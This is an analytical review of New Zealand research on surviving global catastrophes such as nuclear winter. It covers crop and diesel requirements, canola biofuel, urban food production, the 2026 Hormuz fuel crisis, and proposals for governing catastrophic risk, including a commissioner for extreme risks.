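Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, looked for crops that could feed the country through a nuclear winter. They searched for the smallest area of land that would give everyone 8,686 kilojoules (about 2,080 kilocalories) and 81 grams of protein a day, which is what New Zealanders eat now. They used linear programming, which finds the lowest or highest value of one quantity while keeping others within set limits.

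The best mix was 97% wheat and 3% carrots, which would take 116,000 hectares, or about 19% of the country's cropland. Wheat alone would take 117,000 hectares. Carrots save a little land because a hectare of them yields about a third more energy than a hectare of wheat, but only about half the protein, so growing more of them would leave people short of protein. If yields fell by 61%, the best mix would take 297,000 hectares, or 48% of cropland.

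Farmers currently grow much less than this. All the frost-resistant crops with available production data would supply 74% of the population's energy after a war without a nuclear winter, and 29% in the severe case. The resulting shortfalls of 26% and 71% leave out meat and milk, which is why they appear to conflict with the large surplus in the export study. Cattle and sheep could keep grazing, because the main pasture grasses also resist frost. If half of the diet came from livestock and other foods, the present crops would cover the other half in every case except the severe one. The 71% figure therefore measures how exposed New Zealand would be if livestock farming failed too, and is not a forecast of how many people would starve.

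Wheat may also be a riskier choice than the optimisation suggests. Young winter wheat can survive below −10°C, but frosts of −2°C to −4°C can damage cereals once they are in ear. Green lists wheat among the crops that unseasonal frost could destroy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that in Southland, the far south of the country, a 3°C drop might stop grain from ripening at all. They recommend local climate modelling, which would show where wheat can be grown reliably.

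### How much diesel a minimum diet needs

New Zealand used 3.7 billion litres of diesel in 2019, or about 10 million litres a day. The 21-day minimum reserve the government announced in 2022 comes to about 213 million litres. In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues worked out how much of this the country would need to grow a bare minimum of food.

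For wheat, they multiplied 117,000 hectares by 43 litres of diesel per hectare, which gives 5 million litres a year. The harvest would fill about 33,600 trucks, which would burn another 0.4 million litres if each made a 20-kilometre round trip to a processing site. New Zealand normally uses the total of 5.4 million litres in half a day.

| Food supplying the whole population | Land, normal climate (hectares) | Diesel a year, normal climate (litres) | Diesel a year, severe nuclear winter (litres) |
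|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 117,000 | 5.4 million | 13.3 million |
| Potatoes | 84,000 | 12.3 million | 27.8 million |
| Dairy | 642,000 | 38.7 million | 93.8 million |

Potatoes need less land than wheat, but each hectare of potatoes takes nearly three times as much diesel, and the crop is much heavier to move. Dairy needs seven times as much diesel as wheat for the same food energy, which is a drawback for New Zealand because its food surplus is mostly milk.

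The reserve holds enough diesel to power the minimum wheat crop for decades, but diesel keeps for only about 6 to 24 months, and farms would have to compete for it with hospitals, freight and other users. Off-road farm work normally takes just 8% of the country's diesel. Even if New Zealanders cut their total use by 90%, the reserve would run out in about seven months. Boyd's own figure is about 160 days in a prolonged catastrophe, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Growing for our own needs*. In the first year, then, who gets the fuel matters more than how much is stored. The 2020 National Fuel Plan named critical customers such as emergency services and food distributors, but it did not specify how many litres each would need, and it appears to have left out farm machinery.

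In a longer crisis, farmers would need to grow their fuel. Boyd and colleagues chose canola, a frost-resistant oilseed that New Zealand already produces for cooking oil. A hectare gives about 3.1 tonnes of seed, and the oil from it can replace about 1,230 litres of ordinary diesel. Fuelling the minimum wheat crop would take about 4,400 hectares of canola, plus 230 more to fuel the canola farming itself. This is 6.5 times the area of canola grown in 2020 but only 1% of the land used for grain. In a severe nuclear winter, the cold would cut the yields of both crops and, with longer truck journeys, the area needed would rise to about 35,000 hectares.

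The necessary factory would be fairly small. A plant at Rolleston, near Christchurch, can already press about 14 million litres of canola oil a year, but it makes food oil and would need extra equipment to turn that into biodiesel. Many engines cannot run on a high proportion of biodiesel. Renewable diesel, which refiners make by treating the oil with hydrogen, avoids this problem but requires a different kind of refinery.

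Boyd and colleagues call their results bare minimums. They left out food waste, the fuel needed to carry seed and fertiliser to farms, and most of the transport from processing plant to kitchen. They also assumed that electricity and irrigation would keep working and that farmers would get normal yields even without imported fertiliser and pesticides. Other researchers had earlier estimated that Oceania would lose 39% of its wheat without industrial inputs, but they also assumed that farmers had no machinery. The true loss could be smaller and still substantially increase the land and fuel required.

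### Feeding a city

Growing food close to where people live saves transport fuel. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, examined how much food could be grown this way in Palmerston North, a city of about 91,800 people surrounded by farmland. They used Google Earth to measure the usable lawn and garden on 96 randomly chosen house lots, and found an average of 150 square metres per lot. Across the city's 26,304 houses, that makes 3.9 square kilometres. Parks, school grounds, sports fields and golf courses add another 3.4 square kilometres.

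The best crop for this land was peas, which needed 292 square metres to feed one person for a year. If residents planted three-quarters of the available space, they could feed about 18,750 people, or 20% of the city. Feeding everyone else would take at least 1,140 hectares of potatoes on nearby farmland, and another 110 hectares of canola would fuel the tractors. The calculation estimates the minimum land the city would need and is not a proposed diet.

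In the worst case modelled for a severe nuclear winter, residents growing turnips and chicory could feed only 3% of the city. Farms outside the city would need to grow about 6,300 hectares of sugar beet and 1,500 hectares of canola. This case assumes second-best crops as well as the cold, so it overstates how much land a well-planned city would need.

The model assumes that people have seed, know how to garden, can water their crops and don't steal from each other. But it counts only one harvest a year and leaves out greenhouses, chickens and fruit trees. Skill could matter a great deal. Two experienced growers reported yields of Jerusalem artichokes and peas that would feed a person from 113 square metres, though Boyd and Wilson kept this out of their main result.

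The nearby fields matter more than the other half of the plan because they would feed four times as many people with far less labour. But Palmerston North alone would need an area equal to about an eighth of what the whole country now plants in potatoes. Finding enough seed potatoes and machinery would be hard after the ships had stopped, so Boyd and Wilson want councils to protect the land and start growing on it beforehand.

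### What NZCat wants to build

In 2022 Boyd, Wilson and several colleagues started the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project, or NZCat, with money from philanthropists. Like the Planning Council team, they relied heavily on asking practitioners. They opened a survey to anyone with expert knowledge of the country's transport, energy, food, water or communications, and interviewed experts about a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, according to Adapt Research. In October 2023 they presented the work in a webinar and put it to an expert panel. An open survey is good for finding weaknesses that outsiders would miss, but less useful for judging how likely or serious they are, because people who already worry about catastrophes are more likely to answer.

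In 2023, officials were looking at how to make existing roads, power lines and pipes tougher. In *Submission to the New Zealand Government* that year, the main proposal from Boyd, Wilson and colleagues at NZCat was that the government should also build things the country lacks and would need to survive, including biofuel refineries, coastal shipping and stockpiles of seed. They wanted the state to pay for these where companies could not make money from them.

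Ships matter because New Zealand's population is spread over two main islands, and trucks need ferries to cross between them. Adapt Research describes the country's coastal and inter-island shipping as far from ready for a catastrophe. Mike Hodgkinson, an independent researcher who works with Boyd on shipping, warns in the Bioenergy Association's *Biofuels key to food security and shipping resilience for NZ* (2025) that many kinds of event could halt shipping for months or longer. Ships that burn imported fuel would not help for long, so the case for ships depends partly on the case for biofuel.

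The team's ideas for using electricity include moving food on the North Island's electrified railways and grazing animals near the tracks. All of their food plans rely on the grid, so an electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that destroyed it would be much more dangerous than a loss of trade alone. They also ask the government to find out which essential services depend on foreign cloud and internet companies. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the Reserve Bank consider keeping a stock of paper money or gold coins in case the payment system fails.

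NZCat's submission does not put a price on this programme, but it calls for immediate investment, funded by borrowing so that future beneficiaries share the cost. The fuel paper is more cautious and recommends building refineries only as far as is cost-effective, allowing for the chance of disaster, which is very uncertain. Wilson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.3% to 3% a year for nuclear war and think these may now be too low. For eruptions at least as large as Tambora in 1815, they put the chance at about one in six per century.

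Boyd and colleagues argue that a biofuel refinery may be a better investment than more diesel tanks, which could become useless as the country switches to electric vehicles. The refinery would also reduce emissions in normal years. But canola is an expensive raw material, and the government has abandoned a law that would have required fuel companies to sell some biofuel. Judging by the fuel paper's figures, a simpler first step might be to set aside 15 million litres of fuel for farms and replace it before it spoils. That would cover a year of minimum wheat production even in a severe nuclear winter. A refinery would be much more valuable if trade stopped for several years.

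### The fuel crisis of 2026

In March 2026, conflict in the Middle East nearly stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade normally passes through the strait, and around 80% of the crude goes to Asian refineries, according to MBIE's *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026). Those refineries supply New Zealand, which closed its only refinery in 2022. Fuel importers have had to hold minimum stocks since January 2025, but these can include fuel on ships in New Zealand's surrounding waters.

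The government drew up a fuel plan whose later phases could give priority to emergency services, freight and food supply chains (investingLive, *New Zealand prepares fuel contingency plan as Hormuz risks threaten supply*). Ministers also let companies import fuel that met Australian standards for up to 12 months. In May they agreed with Singapore that neither country would restrict exports to the other during an economic upheaval. Dodd (2026), in *How should NZ boost its fuel security?*, observed that the deal also showed how heavily New Zealand depends on fuel stored and refined overseas.

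The government also began paying for more diesel storage at Marsden Point, the site of the old refinery. The extra storage would add about nine days' supply. Officials had investigated the idea in 2022, but the government had not gone ahead, according to *Fuel Framework*, an article by the law firm Buddle Findlay.

In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd said that his team had published on the fuel vulnerability in 2023 and that the foreign ministry had modelled the same scenario in July 2025. He called the lack of preparation "an institutional failure" and asked for a public register of the country's vulnerabilities with costed ways to fix them. The delay at Marsden Point supports his complaint, since the government had to buy in a hurry what it could have built before the crisis.

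The crisis also supports his claim that preparing for a catastrophe helps in lesser emergencies, at least for stored diesel. It is weaker evidence for canola refineries or vegetable plots on golf courses. In *Fuel Supply Disruption*, a report on threats to New Zealand's diesel, Twomey and West say the most immediate effect of a disruption like the Hormuz closure is higher prices, and paying more for fuel is a very different problem from being unable to buy any.

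## How governments should assess and govern catastrophic risk

Fuel reserves and biofuel refineries cost money now and may never be useful. How much a government should spend on them depends partly on whose lives it counts. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, asked whether New Zealand should value only people alive today or future generations too, and how much it should discount future years of life. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for 37% as much as one today, and at 3% it counts for 5%.

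### Whose lives count

Boyd and Wilson saw merit in several answers to the question of how much a country owes future generations. Most people would forgive a woman who spent $100,000 on an operation for her sister, even though the money could have saved 1,000 starving children, and duties may weaken with distance in time as they do with distance in kinship. But a country that cares less about distant generations would also seem to owe less for wrongs done to past ones, which is awkward in New Zealand, where the government settles claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. A policy that predictably kills people in 300 years also seems wrong, even though nobody can say who they will be.

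To illustrate the stakes, they supposed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next year. They valued a year of life at NZ$45,000, roughly GDP per person, and assumed the population would stay at six million from 2040. Counting everyone over the next 1,000 years at a 1% discount rate puts 585 million life-years at risk. Multiplying that by $45,000 and then by 0.1% gives about $26 billion, which they said the country could rationally spend to eliminate the risk. The other dollar figures below apply the same calculation to their other life-year totals.

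| Who counts | Discount rate | Life-years at risk | Value of removing a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 1,000 years | 1% | 585 million | $26 billion |
| Everyone over 100 years | 1% | 363 million | $16 billion |
| Everyone over 1,000 years | 3% | 186 million | $8.4 billion |
| Only people alive now | 1% | 70 million | $3.2 billion |
| Only people alive now | 3% | 53 million | $2.4 billion |

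Without discounting, the thousand-year total would be about six billion life-years and the answer would be about $270 billion, which is what six million people would produce in a year at $45,000 each.

Even $2.4 billion is about a hundred times the yearly budget that Boyd and Wilson later suggested for a government unit on AI and other catastrophic risks. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, which New Zealand could not do alone. A programme that removed a hundredth of it would be worth $24 million. The estimate also assumes that the catastrophe kills every New Zealander, although the paper's definition of existential risk includes the end of organised civilisation, which some people would survive. Boyd's research on refuges suggests that New Zealanders would be among the people most likely to survive.

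Boyd and Wilson wanted the public to choose among these positions through surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori gatherings), and thought it crucial to establish Māori views. Future generations cannot take part, and participants might decide that future lives count for very little. That would weaken the case for prevention less than one might expect, because the amounts at stake are large even when counting only people alive today.

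Boyd has since said on the Effective Altruism Forum that he isn't a strong longtermist, meaning someone who thinks the far future matters most in deciding what to do now. He objects to including quadrillions of future people in a calculation when humanity has yet to decide how many people there should be. He also thinks that ministers find longtermism esoteric, and that the cost-effectiveness methods that health services ordinarily use are enough to justify work on existential risk.

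### Counting existential risks at the United Nations

New Zealand cannot prevent most global catastrophes by itself, so Boyd and Wilson also looked at what governments were doing together. For *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers* (2020), they searched the UN Digital Library and counted 97 mentions of existential risks. Nuclear war accounted for 67 (69%), leaving 30 for all other threats and for existential risk in general. They urged UN members to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes. On the Adapt Research blog, they concluded that threats of human extinction had not received appropriate attention in international governance.

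Counting mentions is a rough way to measure attention. Diplomats can tighten the rules on biological weapons without ever describing a pandemic as existential, and a search for such language would miss their work. It could also count speeches that led to no action. The UN already had arrangements for dealing with near-Earth objects, which Boyd and Wilson presented as a model, yet asteroids account for at most 30 of the 97 mentions. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* instead maps how the world governs each hazard, and criticises the few earlier studies for relying on a more cursory overview.

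International bodies' language on catastrophic risk has changed since 2020. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) reviewed 302 hazards, from a list the council had compiled with the UN's disaster agency, to identify those that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks", including nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson complain that the pact lacks developed ways of putting this into practice. They also point out that the UN's 2025 hazard profiles cover asteroid impacts and large eruptions but omit nuclear war. A new count of mentions would presumably look better than the one from 2020, but it would not measure whether the world was safer.

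### What national risk assessments leave out

A national risk assessment ranks the dangers a country faces by likelihood and impact, often looking less than five years ahead. In a 2023 paper in the journal Risk Analysis, Boyd and Wilson showed that the ranking can depend on choices that officials rarely explain. They invented six risks and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the decision rule for setting priorities. The order changed in seven of the eight analyses. Because the risks were hypothetical, the results don't show how often undisclosed assumptions change the order in real assessments.

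Many governments present the results of risk assessments on a coloured grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Boyd and Wilson give an example in which two risks sit close together near the high-priority corner, even though one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other. They would replace the grid with a numerical ranking based on agreed assumptions.

They also examined five countries' assessments and found few or no global catastrophic risks in them. The researcher Kevin Kohler had studied nine and found a similar gap. Norway's assessment mentions that a large eruption could cool the earth by several degrees but does not discuss what this would do to the world. Most assessments had not allowed for a pandemic as bad as Covid-19, which killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected.

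Boyd and Wilson base their argument for including such risks on expected annual harm, the probability of an event in a given year multiplied by the harm it would cause. They estimated that several existential risks each have a higher expected annual harm than all the usual natural hazards combined, even if only people alive today count. Under the 2018 assumptions, for example, a 0.1% annual chance of killing six million people comes to 6,000 expected deaths a year. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the figure falls to 60. At one in a million it is six, the same as for an earthquake that kills 600 people once a century.

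So the risk would still belong in the assessment even if the 0.1% were far too high, though an error of that size could move it from the top of the ranking to a place alongside floods. The 2018 paper cited much higher estimates than its own example, including one of 25% or more for this century. But *Database of existential risk estimates* warns that there are very few such estimates and that people may anchor on them too strongly. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, which is also a reason to suspect that the chance of extinction is low.

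Boyd and Wilson reply that official probabilities are shaky too. Switzerland put the annual chance of a very severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 five years later. The reply is only partly fair, because scientists can look for evidence of old solar storms in tree rings but have no past AI takeovers to study. Large eruptions are the easiest addition to defend, because geologists can use physical evidence to improve their estimates.

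A briefing from PHCC, the public health centre that Wilson co-directs, also overstated the odds when it called catastrophes with a 1% annual chance "almost inevitable" at some point this century. A constant 1% annual chance amounts to about 63% over a hundred years, and less over the remaining years of this century.

*Democratising Risk* objects more fundamentally that expected-value methods are hard to justify when uncertainty is this deep. Boyd praised the critique and said he often prefers "maximin", a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That preference is hard to reconcile with the recommendation to rank risks by expected harm, because a government following maximin would worry about the worst case however unlikely it was. The two rules could lead to very different budgets.

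### The American and British examples

Boyd and Wilson's favourite model is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Adapt Research lists the six threats the Act requires the government to assess: pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. The Act also requires plans to keep basic necessities available after a catastrophe.

The research organisation RAND (2024) carried out the assessment. It described what causes each risk, how uncertain the risk is and whether it is likely to change over the next decade, but estimated likelihoods and consequences only "where feasible". It found that global catastrophic risk had been rising overall and would probably keep rising. New Zealand could borrow much of this work. For example, the probability of a supervolcanic eruption does not depend on which country assesses it, so officials in Wellington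 could concentrate on how an eruption would affect New Zealand.

Britain publishes its risk register, so outsiders can criticise it. In 2021 Boyd and Wilson found that the register mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and AI only once in passing. Hilton, drawing on 12 interviews with civil servants, told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment process did not sufficiently explore unlikely but severe risks or those whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the British method, recommended transparent assumptions and openness to challenge. By 2025 Britain had also published an analysis of chronic risks, which gradually weaken a country over years.

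Boyd and Wilson now write that taking global catastrophic risks seriously "has become standard practice among comparable nations". Their evidence is mostly American and British, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their finding two years earlier that almost no national assessments included these risks. New Zealand seems less far behind than they suggest. It is doing roughly what most countries do, though that may still be too little.

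### A commissioner for extreme risks

Good assessments achieve little if nobody has to act on them. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) argued that ministries are too busy with daily work, too specialised and too exposed to electoral pressure to manage such threats. They wanted a body that would anticipate risks, compare them across government and coordinate the response, and that would be apolitical, transparent, adaptable and accountable for results. They compared several ways of setting it up.

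| Option | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to decision makers | Secretive and open to political use |
| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with a duty to report in public | Government can ignore the advice |
| Select committee of MPs | Likely to last and can hold inquiries | Inherently political |
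| Auditor-General | Already exists and reports to Parliament | Risk would be one task among many |
| Ministry for the Future | Brings experts together | Answers to a minister |
| Futures adviser in every ministry | Uses existing expertise | Nobody compares risks across ministries |

They chose the commissioner, possibly working with a select committee. They modelled the role on New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment, who advises independently of ministers. The new commissioner would also help departments with the long-term insights briefings that a 2020 law requires them to publish every three years.

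Boyd and Wilson's comparison gave the winning option, a commissioner, an advantage because they judged existing bodies by how they work in practice but said that a commissioner could have all the right features "by design". They acknowledged that governments sometimes ignore the environment commissioner, and recalled that a series of reports on risk stopped when the chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman, left and the government changed. A legal mandate and guaranteed funding would help a commissioner survive a change of government, but would not make ministers take the advice. Gluckman and his colleague Anne Bardsley preferred to give the oversight role to the Auditor-General, which would be quicker because the office already exists.

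By 2025 Boyd and Wilson were also suggesting a chief risk officer and joint exercises involving government, companies and civil society. They want legislation to define basic needs such as water, food, energy and communications, and to guarantee them indefinitely during a global catastrophe. But a law cannot supply diesel once fuel imports stop, as their own work on food and fuel makes clear. Such a law would be useful mainly before a catastrophe, if it forced agencies to show how they would meet the guarantee and to build whatever was missing. The American requirement for plans is less ambitious and easier to enforce.

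### The government's hazards briefing

Boyd and Wilson set out their latest position in a response to the draft briefing on hazards that the government published in August 2025. They praised officials for moving from recovery after disasters towards prevention, for recognising that abrupt catastrophes can happen and for linking resilience to prosperity. In a separate commentary, Wilson and colleagues liked the briefing's discussion of trade-offs and its attention to the concentrated supply of computer chips.

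Boyd and Wilson's main objection was that the draft dealt mostly with familiar local hazards. It discussed New Zealand's volcanoes but not a distant eruption that could cool the world or block trade. It did not mention nuclear war, and they thought omitting conflict was especially dangerous for a country so dependent on shipping. They also criticised the draft for treating hazards as largely separate events.

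They would prefer officials to use a "stress–trigger–crisis" model, which Thomas Homer-Dixon, founder of the Cascade Institute, helped to develop. Stresses are slow pressures such as rivalry between great powers, economic inequality or reliance on a few large food exporters. A trigger is a sudden event, and a crisis follows when the trigger pushes a weakened system into failure and the damage spreads. For example, an eruption in Indonesia might cover South-East Asian ports in ash. If world trade was already fragile, the disruption could spread to fuel and then to food in countries the ash never reached.

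This is a sensible way to look for weak points, but it would be difficult to test. With 14 stresses and a long list of possible triggers, almost any crisis would fit the model after the fact, and the model does not predict which one will happen. Boyd and Wilson also want governments to tackle root causes such as destructive competition between countries, though they admit that "fixing root causes is hard". Their practical advice, to prepare for a loss of imports whatever the cause, doesn't depend on the theory.

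They cite a UN estimate that investment in resilience returns an average of $15 for each dollar. That average is little help in judging whether a particular measure against nuclear winter would be worth the money. They suggest paying for such measures through borrowing and through higher carbon charges and taxes on tobacco, alcohol, gambling and junk food.

### Public opinion and the case for caution

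Most of the public seems willing to support new institutions. Kerr and colleagues surveyed 1,012 adults in 2024, weighting the sample to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Besides the 66% who wanted government plans, 60% backed a commission or agency to monitor and report on catastrophic risks. Boyd and Wilson put support for institutional reforms at 56–63%. Only 8–15% of respondents opposed the proposals, while about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support rose with age, education, income and especially trust in scientists, but differed little between left and right.

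With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so even 56% is probably a real majority. However, the proposals as Kerr and colleagues summarise them included no costs, and people might answer differently if they had to choose between a new agency and shorter hospital waiting lists. A citizens' assembly could put that choice to them, and Kerr and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberation.

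Officials have some good reasons to keep parts of a risk assessment secret. A detailed list of weak points in the power grid would help an attacker, and a frank estimate of the chance of war could offend another government. Boyd and Wilson accepted in 2021 that the most sensitive material might need redacting. They argued for publishing the rest because a government that admits to a risk in public has to deal with it or explain why it won't. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and the usual security arguments for it don't apply to a volcanic winter, which no enemy can cause.

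There is also a reasonable case for concentrating on familiar hazards. Earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves cause 95% of the world's recorded economic losses from disasters, although this excludes pandemics. Officials know roughly how often these events happen and which measures reduce the damage. They can also expect to see results, such as a strengthened bridge surviving a flood, whereas a nuclear winter plan may go unused for a century.

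Some policymakers also doubt the whole subject. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed officials and others involved in governing new technologies, and found that scepticism was one of four main themes. *Global existential risks* (2023), by the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, reported growing scepticism about the philosophy behind existential risk and the motives of some prominent supporters. Boyd's preference for ordinary cost-effectiveness answers the philosophical complaint well, but it does not give officials evidence that a particular measure would work.

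New Zealand has become somewhat more open about the risks it faces. In 2021 its national risk register was secret and apparently covered 42 risks. By 2025 there was a public version, though it left out nuclear war. In November 2025 Boyd and Wilson were still proposing a commissioner, four years after they first proposed one. New Zealand adopted some of the measures they recommend for a loss of trade, such as more fuel storage, only with the fuel crisis of 2026.
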